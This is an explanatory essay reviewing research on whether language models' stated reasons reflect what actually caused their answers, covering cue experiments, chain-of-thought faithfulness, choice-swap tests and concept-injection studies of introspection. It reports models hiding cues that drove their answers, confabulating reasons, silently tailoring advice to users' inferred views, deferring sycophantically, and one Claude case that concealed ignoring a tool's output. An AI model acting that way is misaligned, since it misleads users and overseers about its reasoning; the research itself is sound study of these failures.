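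*KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards for declining to answer can make a model decline far too often. But *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

Recent results suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing on short factual questions. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures how often a model makes up an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Grok 4.20 set a record by doing this only about one time in five, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an updated version of the benchmark (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*).

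A model that rarely gives false answers to short questions may still make false claims in explanations. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about invented species of microbes and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". GPT-5-nano, a small model, did best, giving a false answer only 0.5% of the time. On HalluHard's open-ended conversations, the same model had a hallucination rate of 85.1%. The two tests differ in subject and scoring, but an explanation is more like the conversations because it contains many claims and the user rarely tells the model that it may answer "NA".

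### Firmly learned falsehoods

A model can learn a falsehood as firmly as a fact. Suppose its training text often repeated the myth that Einstein failed mathematics at school. Ten sampled answers might all repeat it, giving a semantic entropy of zero. Einstein's name would activate the known-name feature, and in the Delegate Game the model would be unlikely to pass the question on. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address consistent errors learned from training data. A probe trained on right and wrong answers might catch some of them, but probably only those similar to errors researchers had already labelled.

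A model can also guess consistently. If it is asked ten times why the small-town bakery closed, it might give rising costs as the reason every time, and the low entropy of its answers would make the guess look like knowledge.

The same problem affects a model's explanations of itself. In all ten samples, Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably describe adding by carrying the 1, so semantic entropy would not reveal that it adds differently.

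## Reasons supplied after the answer was settled

An observer can test a model's stated reasons by changing its choice, or the cause of that choice, and checking whether the reasons still fit. This reveals more than repeating the question, because a model may give the same reason every time, whatever determined its answer. Psychologists first used this method with people.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when counting what they said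 in interviews afterwards. In the remaining cases, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Some of their reasons cannot have been the real ones. A participant who had picked a blonde woman might, after the swap, say they chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons fit only the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph, so the real preference sometimes still influenced the explanation. But raters who didn't know which rounds contained a swap found the reasons for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those for unswapped ones. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found it in moral opinions too. Their trick questionnaire reversed views that people had just stated, and 69% of participants missed at least one of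 two reversals. Participants often argued coherently for the opposite of their original position.

Someone who defends a choice they never made may know that they didn't make it, so "blindness" may be the wrong word. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports a computer version of the experiment, in which 41 people chose between photographs and each encountered eight swaps. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards picked out 84% of them from a sheet of all the pairs, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Ten people never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. One participant was audibly surprised and then gave reasons anyway. The study doesn't prove that participants in the 2005 experiment noticed the swaps, because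 this version used no card trick and showed each photograph for five seconds, which made swaps easier to notice.

The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that people can produce a convincing false reason when they need one, and that a listener can't tell it from a true one. They also mention a more radical interpretation, that people make up their ordinary reasons in the same way, but the experiment can't establish that.

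### Swapping a model's choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar test on 15 language models. Each model compared two chatbot replies, chose the better one and said why. Wu then thanked it for preferring the reply it had rejected and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 dismissed a reply as "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as focused, clear and relevant after being told it had chosen that reply.

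The comparison with people is loose, because a person has to remember which face they picked, while a model still has its earlier choice in the text. Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had first given only a letter, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also did significantly worse, while six remained almost perfect. All the models still had the letter in the text, so those that failed had the information they needed.

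The models may have been deferring to the user, much as some of Grassi's participants deferred to the experimenter. In another condition, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched its choice in 91.4% of trials. A model that switches under such mild pressure will usually give reasons for its new choice, and those reasons can't explain its original one.

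*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) is closer to the card trick. While a model was writing its reply, a program replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "rowboat". The share of replies in which the model remarked on the odd word ranged from 1% to 46% across 19 open models, but models stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of all replies. In their other remarks, they attributed the word to a typo, a mistake in the user's question or a joke. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful. The program had inserted the word, so this explanation was confabulation in the broad sense.

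The test was difficult for the models, however, because the program kept replacing "the" in any comment they made about the problem. Most replies became incoherent or kept returning to the replacement word. All the models were also small enough to run on a single graphics card.

A model can even explain an earlier choice that it never made. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), two models were shown ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly. The text up to that point was the same in every run, and so was each model's internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When later asked for their choice, the models gave answers spread across the ten options and justified whichever option they had named. When the researchers wrote a secret choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, the models gave that choice about 99.9%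 probability and repeated the reason, so they could retrieve a hidden choice when there was one.

### Planting a cue

In a hidden-cue experiment, researchers change what causes the answer instead of the answer itself. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a cue that favours a particular answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. They then have good reason to think the cue caused the switch, so they check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue.

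The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one cue in that study was to give the correct option the same letter in every example in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought argued in detail for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

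Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. When the models followed a cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These results matter because many researchers treat the chain of thought as a record of how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on the subject relied on this assumption for their methods or safety claims.

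Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions from general exams and graduate-level science. Each cue pointed to a wrong answer. The model switched to the cued answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs with a written cue. Young then used two methods to measure how often the models acknowledged the cue. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought presented the answer as depending on the cue. The second counted any phrase from a set list, such as "the professor said", as acknowledgment and had three other models vote on the remaining cases.

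| Cue | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrases and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

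The row for the professor shows how much the result depends on the definition of acknowledgment. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases they argued as if the professor's opinion hadn't decided the matter. By Claude's judgement, acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in the 2025 study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A single percentage from such a test is therefore weak evidence of how honest a model's reasoning is in general, though comparisons within one study are more informative.

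Some of the switches to the cued answer may also have happened by chance. Young ran each question once without a cue, and almost any added sentence can change a close decision. A model that switched by chance had nothing to acknowledge. This problem most affects weak cues, such as the claim about an earlier answer, which changed the answer in only 650 cases.

Young's most important finding for ordinary users is that models often leave the cue out of the final reply, which is usually the only part users see. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the cue in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of their final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the cue may be missing simply because a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning.

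Cues in real use are seldom as blunt as a leaked answer key. An assistant that can search a user's email may infer the user's politics and shape its advice to suit them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested this with 15 open models, on questions such as how to approach a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw emails, notes or browsing history. Gema and colleagues looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer, since a model can mention a preference in passing and then adopt it without saying so. If $f$ is the share of answers that follow the preference, and $s$ is the share of those answers with a stated decision, the share that follow it silently is

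$$u = f(1 - s)$$

If half of the answers follow the preference and a fifth of those include a stated decision, then 40% of all answers follow the preference without one.

Every model stated its decision less often when the preference came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, even with identical wording. Every model also stated it less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. Because each question had only two sides, a model that ignored the preference could still have picked the favoured one. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without the cue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

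### Cutting the reasoning short

A hidden cue tests whether an explanation leaves something out. Timing tests ask whether the model needed its reasoning at all. Lanham and colleagues introduced the simplest one in 2023, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts. They stopped the chain of thought partway and made the model answer at once. If the reasoning for a question $q$ has steps $c_1, \ldots, c_n$, the answer after step $k$ is

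$$a_k \sim p(\cdot \mid q, c_1, \ldots, c_k)$$

Suppose a model's final answer is B. If it also chooses B with no reasoning, and whenever its reasoning is stopped after any step, the written steps made no difference to the outcome. If it chooses C when stopped before step 6 and B when stopped any time after it, step 6 probably mattered.

Researchers can also look in the model's activations for the answer it has yet to give. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares three estimates of the final answer at each point in the reasoning: one from a probe of the activations, one from forcing the model to answer, and one from a monitor that sees only the text so far. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor could predict the answer. The paper calls this early reasoning performative. On harder tasks, the estimates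 improved together as the reasoning progressed, which suggests the model was still working out the answer.

A model may still revise an answer that is available early. Someone who suspects the right answer at once may work through the problem to check it, and would give the same answer if interrupted. Stronger evidence comes from changing the early answer inside the model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used the difference between the average activations for opposite answers to find a direction that indicated which answer the model favored before it wrote any reasoning. Pushing the activations along that direction made the model change its answer, so the early signal influenced the outcome.

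When experimenters chose a wrong answer and pushed models towards it, the models wrote arguments to support it. Sometimes they invented false facts. At other times they stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow, and often both the facts and the logic were wrong.

Other tasks show no sign of an early answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once and in the same role, so that no superficial clue reveals the answer. At the end of the question, a probe identified the model's final answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% by chance. A different probe might have found a signal that this one missed, and the result covers only puzzles that the model solved. The paper also describes how timing tests in general can mislead. A model that discusses several candidates in turn must represent each name just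 before writing it, so a probe may detect the next name instead of a settled answer.

Mistakes in a model's written reasoning can also help show whether its answer depended on that reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then later adds up the sides using 13 without mentioning a correction. It can't have got the 13 by following its written steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors deliberately and measures whether they affect what the model writes next. The model is relying on a step if it repeats the planted error in its answer, but not if it ignores the error.

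Cues are related to when a model settles on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counted the reasoning steps that affected the answer in 100 examples, with and without a cue. Adding the cue sharply reduced the number of these steps, even in the 37 examples where the model had chosen the cued answer without it. In those examples the answer stayed the same but depended less on the written reasoning, so checking only for changed answers would have missed the effect.

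### The model that already had 491

In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers found that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one case. A user asked the model to run code to get the result of a simple calculation. The correct result was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its instructions said that the user could not see tool outputs, but also that it should report results accurately.

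The rigged tool returned 492, so the 491 in Claude's reply did not come from the code, though a user would have assumed it did. We can't tell from the reply alone where 491 came from. Claude might have worked it out before calling the tool, or it might have seen 492, found it suspicious and redone the sum.

The researchers first used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into readable text. The translations suggested that Claude had calculated 491 in advance and returned to that result when it wrote the reply. They also mentioned deception, but only at the point where Claude wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

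The translations often contain invented details, so they are not reliable enough evidence on their own. The researchers put more trust in themes that recur at several positions in the text, and they checked this one with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude was reading the problem, before it called the tool, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's output. Both features contributed to the final answer, but the earlier one had more influence.

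Two methods with different weaknesses therefore support the same sequence of events. The evidence for the timing is stronger than the evidence about deception, which rests on the translations alone. The case comes from a single conversation, so it shows that a model can silently choose its own earlier result but doesn't show how often this happens.

Claude was right to trust 491, but it should not have left the user with a false impression of where the number came from. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong and might then have trusted a broken tool.

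### A missing cause is not always an unused one

In hidden-cue experiments, an explanation counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning it. A cue can change the answer directly, while the model writes unrelated reasons, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Suppose a professor's opinion makes a model reconsider option C and find a good argument for it that it had overlooked. That argument leads to the answer, although the model never mentions the professor.

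Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave Claude a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its activations showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. The hint shaped the whole derivation, but Claude never gave it as a reason. When an explanation leaves out a cue, the omission is therefore poor evidence that the explanation and the answer have separate causes. Determining whether they do requires tracing the cue through the model's activations.

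The objection weakens the claim that unmentioned cues make the written reasoning irrelevant. The explanation is still incomplete, because the model would have given a different answer without the professor. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include every cause that was critical to the answer, and both explanations fail that standard.

A reason given after the answer was settled can still be valid. If a model settles on 30 centimetres as the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres before it calculates that the long side is $\sqrt{25 + 144} = 13$, the calculation still proves the answer. A reader who can follow the mathematics can also expose a derivation built backwards from a false hint by checking the steps. Barez and colleagues similarly treat some incomplete reasoning as useful if someone validates it, but call reasoning that hides a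 bias actively misleading.

Judgements are harder to check, because there are often respectable reasons on both sides. DeepSeek-V3 produced arguments for whichever chatbot reply Wu told it that it had chosen, and each argument would have looked reasonable on its own. A reader who suspects a model of doing the same can open a new conversation, tell the model that it chose the other option and ask for its reasons. If the second set of reasons is as convincing as the first, neither is much reason to prefer one option.

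## Experiments that plant a concept and ask the model to report it

In concept injection, researchers add the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread" to a running model and ask the model whether it notices anything. Because they create the state that the model has to report, they know what a correct report would be. When a model instead praises a chatbot reply that it never chose, researchers know that its reasons are wrong, but not what the right ones would have been. The text is the same with and without the injection, so a model that can tell whether a concept was injected must be using its activations.

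### How to inject a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector (a list of numbers) for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for 100 other words $w$ removed whatever the requests had in common:

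$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} h_w$$

During the test, a program multiplies this vector by a strength $\alpha$ and adds it to the activations at the same layer:

$$h \to h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

In the prompt, the experimenters tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half of the trials. They then ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues while the model writes its reply.

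A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, names the right concept and claims to detect an injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model can also infer an injection from words it has already written. In one trial, the model first reported detecting nothing, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, described this as odd and changed its answer.

Naming an injected concept is less impressive than reporting that one was injected, since adding the vector for a word makes the model more likely to write that word. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) demonstrates this with two models of a different design, using injections along directions found with a tool called the J-lens. The researchers wrote the start of the reply, up to "The thought is about the word", so the model only had to supply the next word. One model gave the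 injected concept as its top choice for 49 of 101 concepts and the other for 93 of 99. Claiming to detect an injection is harder because a concept such as bread doesn't make "yes" a more likely answer than "no".

### One success in five

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best of the nine Claude models that Lindsey tested, succeeding in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the most effective strength and about two thirds of the way through the layers. In 100 trials without an injection, no model that Anthropic had released to the public claimed to detect one.

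The injections might have made the models more likely to say "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and its rate of "yes" answers did not rise. The vector might also have made the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and the model might have claimed to detect a thought only because that let it do so. In another version of the experiment, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

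The model failed in several ways. Weak injections usually had no visible effect. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. When an injection was very strong, the concept dominated the reply. After "dust", for example, the model described a speck of dust as if it were really there. Even successful replies contained claims that nobody could check, such as that a thought felt "overly intense". When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

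### A word forced into the reply

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an ordinary request for an explanation. The model read a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly, and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey wrote an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally apologised and called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word.

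Injecting the concept only during the follow-up question did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its activations from before the forced word, which it could reach through attention. The injection worked best slightly past the middle layer. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts was ineffective here, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

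This is good evidence that a model can use earlier internal states when it explains itself, even if nobody has told it about injections. Its answer was still false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. The model also invented a reason why "bread" had come to mind, and in one case it then backed away from that explanation. The reply therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state and partly on after-the-fact guesswork.

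### Qwen and the apple

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examined how much such models know about what they detect. They repeated the injected-thought experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model claimed to detect an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

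The models detected injections much more often than they named the concept correctly. Qwen's highest detection rate was 53.9%, at layer 30, and its highest rate of correct naming was 13.9%, at layer 70. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming. These percentages exclude garbled and irrelevant replies. The difference between Qwen's best layers suggests that detection and naming are partly separate abilities.

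When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen may treat "apple" as a typical word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. That can't explain Llama's guesses, because Llama gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% when asked the same thing. Even excluding "apple", both models' wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts.

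Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the detection mechanism is content-agnostic, meaning that it detects that something unusual has happened but not what. They argue that if it also detected the content, wrong guesses would be related to the injected concept. Their grading weakens this argument because it counted related words as correct. If a model said "weather" after an injection of "lightning", the grader marked it right, so only unrelated guesses could count as wrong. However, the grading can't explain why so many of those guesses were "apple".

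Three further experiments support their conclusion without relying on that argument. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald gave the model a hint before the test question by replacing its "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread". This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8%, but its detection rate by at most 11.4 points. Llama showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Neither model claimed a detection when it saw the hint without an injection, so the odd word alone did not produce a "yes".

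Next, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Its detection rate hardly changed, but in layers 50 and above it mentioned the right concept much less often. In layers 20 to 40, there was no significant difference in how often it did so. At least in the later layers, much of Qwen's apparent knowledge of the concept came from the vector influencing its words as it wrote.

The last experiment measured when each part of the answer appeared. Qwen's replies often reported a detection in the first word. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35. If Qwen had already identified the concept by the first word, the right name should not have taken longer to appear than a wrong one. The delay makes sense if "apple" is the default guess and the injection takes time to shift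 the output away from it.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice a reaction in themselves and then make up its cause. Similarly, a reply such as "Yes, I detect a thought about an apple" can combine a real detection with a made-up description. Qwen says no when nothing is injected, so the "yes" depends on the injection. But it may say "apple" whether the injected concept was "algorithms" or "sadness", so that word is close to a pure after-the-fact guess.

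*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing the same imbalance, with models detecting an intervention far more reliably than they identify it. Special training can narrow the gap. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rivera and Africa trained a model that detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts it had not seen in training.

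### How much of the "yes" is bias?

Some of the detections are doubtful too. Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen while showing it a conversation with another model and asking whether someone had injected a thought into the other model. For many injection layers, Qwen answered yes about as often as when asked about itself. Qwen had no way to detect an injection in the other model, so its reports about itself at those layers are poor evidence of detection.

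At layer 30, where Qwen did distinguish the two questions, a strong injection still led it to say 29% of the time that it could feel its hands. It also said in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate for real injections, so bias can explain only part of the effect at that layer.

An earlier version of the paper treated Qwen's lower detection rate for the other model as evidence of direct access to its own states. Lederman and Mahowald lost confidence in this interpretation when they found that the prompt about the other model was much longer. Equally long prompts about Qwen itself lowered the rate by a similar amount.

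Smaller models may appear to detect injected concepts only because the injection biases them toward answering "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that injections made "yes" more likely for all kinds of questions. After correcting for this, it found that the model showed no sensitivity to the injected concept.

Asking where a concept was injected avoids the problem, because a general tendency to say yes doesn't help a model pick the right location. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave models a text with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or nowhere. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, chose the right word in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

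These figures would probably be lower for ordinary concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. The models also made false reports. With one set of labels, Llama picked a word in almost 87% of the trials without an injection.

### A default "no"

Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, looked for the mechanism behind detection, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They found two groups of features, which they call gates and evidence carriers. Gates are most active when there is no injection, and they push the model to answer "no". Evidence carriers become more active as an injection gets stronger, and some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is granite. When enough evidence carriers are active, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes".

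To test this, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but reset the strongest gates to their normal activity. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also measured how often the model named the right concept after they had already written "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for it. This rate fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and naming therefore rely on largely separate mechanisms, as the experiments with Qwen had suggested.

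The detection mechanism also involves more than a single "yes" direction in the activations. With only one such direction, adding A minus B or B minus A could trigger detection for any two concepts A and B, but not both. Both did in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

This ability appeared only after pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, both with and without an injection. In another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, reliable detection first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Macar and colleagues did not find out why preference training has this effect.

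Later training may also teach models to deny having inner states. When the researchers removed the activation direction behind refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false detections rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points with no false detections. Lederman and Mahowald saw signs of a similar effect in trials where Qwen and Llama denied an injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the last layers then reduced them. So a model's "no" is weak evidence that it has no information about an injection.

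The two studies of mechanisms reached different conclusions about the role of attention heads, the units that carry out attention. Macar and colleagues found no single head that mattered for detection, and removing whole attention layers had little effect. Zou and colleagues found that groups of 32 heads influenced whether a model reported an injection, and that one or two others helped choose the word. Both findings may be right, since the models and tasks differed.

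### A prompt mistaken for an injection

Singh and colleagues point out that every injection trial in Lindsey's experiment was also unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd, without any information about the source. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they did not change the activations directly but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it into every response. The table shows how often three models then reported an injected thought when the only other option was that nothing had happened.

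| Model | No intervention | Injected concept | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injected thought more than four times as often after the suggestive prompt as after a real injection. But it couldn't answer that the prompt had influenced it, and a person who had just read a page of instructions to think about sand might reasonably say the thought had been implanted. Singh and colleagues therefore also gave the models a third option, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. None of the models reliably told the three cases apart.

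This failure wasn't always complete. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 40.2% of real injections as injections but only 17.3% of gaslight trials, so its answers contained some information about the difference. Its answers on the real injections alone look like guessing, because it labeled 37.6% of them as prompt manipulations.

The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer where each model detected injections best, and for Llama 3.1 70B this was layer 2 of 80. A change so near the input may affect the later layers in much the same way as a change in the text. Lindsey injected concepts about two thirds of the way through the model, where they might be easier to distinguish from a prompt.

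In another experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while a model read a sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the Claude models did better than chance at getting both right, so the injected concept had not simply replaced the text. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends this kind of test to models that process images. It scores separately whether a model detects the injection, names the concept and reports it as visible in the picture, because a combined score wouldn't show which of these went wrong.

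### Monitoring or an alarm

These results could mean that models monitor their own internal states, or that they have a general mechanism for detecting anything unusual, whether it comes from the prompt or from an injection. The gaslight and apple results support the second reading. Lindsey also suggested anomaly detection as a possible mechanism. Since nobody injects concepts during normal training, the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose.

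The results of Zou and colleagues don't fit a mechanism that responds to any disturbance. Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors did not lead the models to the right position. The models also did not do well when the researchers wrote the concept word into the text instead of injecting it. Whatever produced the models' reports was sensitive to particular kinds of internal change and kept some information about where the change had happened.

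Zou and colleagues go further and argue that detecting an internal anomaly can itself be introspection, if the report depends on the internal change and is not simply a translation of it into words. Singh and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which even passing the test with three options would not show that a model introspects. They would be more convinced if the same signal responded to many kinds of abnormal processing and the model used it to hedge its answers or correct itself.

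A signal that indicates only that something is unusual is of limited use in an explanation. The model still has to guess what is unusual, and the listener can't tell which parts of the reply come from the signal and which are guesses.

### From planted states to ordinary explanations

These experiments show that a language model's statements about itself can depend on its internal states, but they provide much less evidence about how often everyday explanations do. An injected concept stands out because it doesn't belong in the conversation, while the causes of ordinary answers usually do. When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has and answers 8, the "spider" pattern fits the context, so an anomaly detector would not react to it. Nor would it react to a loan applicant's address that influences a decision without being mentioned, since the address is part of the application.

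A useful explanation would also have to identify the detected pattern and state that it contributed to the answer. In most of these experiments, models identified the pattern much less reliably than they detected it. In the forced-word experiment, Opus 4.1 did use an earlier state to judge whether it had caused the word, but the injection misled it.

The conditions were also unusual. In most of the tests, the researchers told the model to expect an injection, and they had searched for the layers and strengths that worked best. Macar and colleagues call the setting highly artificial and say it isn't clear whether the mechanisms they found play a role in other kinds of introspection.

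These limits could also lead us to underestimate current models. Lindsey tested Claude models from 2025 and earlier, and the two most capable ones did best. The large gains from adding a single vector to Gemma suggest that models have more information about their states than they normally report. But Gemma was still reporting concepts that researchers had planted. To test whether a model can report the causes of its ordinary answers, researchers first have to identify those causes.

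## Tracing an explanation back to the computation behind the answer

Researchers have to know what caused an answer to find out whether an explanation drew on that cause. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, wrote the cause into the question. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions that began with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (C)", where C stands for a wrong option. The models also answered every question without that sentence.

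Over 2,116 questions, the cue made Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B choose the expert's wrong option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then completed the line "Why did you choose (C)? Because". In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert. Qwen3-8B did so in 6.4% of its explanations, but more often when it had not followed the cue (16.7%) than when it had (3.1%). The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often.

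A cue may influence an explanation that doesn't mention it, so Eftekharizadeh also looked for the cue inside the models as they wrote their explanations.

### Attribution, copying and reading

Researchers usually offer one of three kinds of evidence that a model used a piece of information. Eftekharizadeh tried all three, each with a control designed to expose false positives.

In attribution, researchers remove or replace a model's components one at a time and measure how much the output changes. A few components can account for most of the cue's effect without carrying the cue, because some components help to write any fluent sentence and removing them would disrupt any explanation. A fair test therefore compares the components with the largest effects against randomly chosen ones of the same kind from the same layers. In preliminary work with a different cue, 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components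 recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as the random ones did, so the method can locate a strong effect. For the explanation, the ratio was only 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set.

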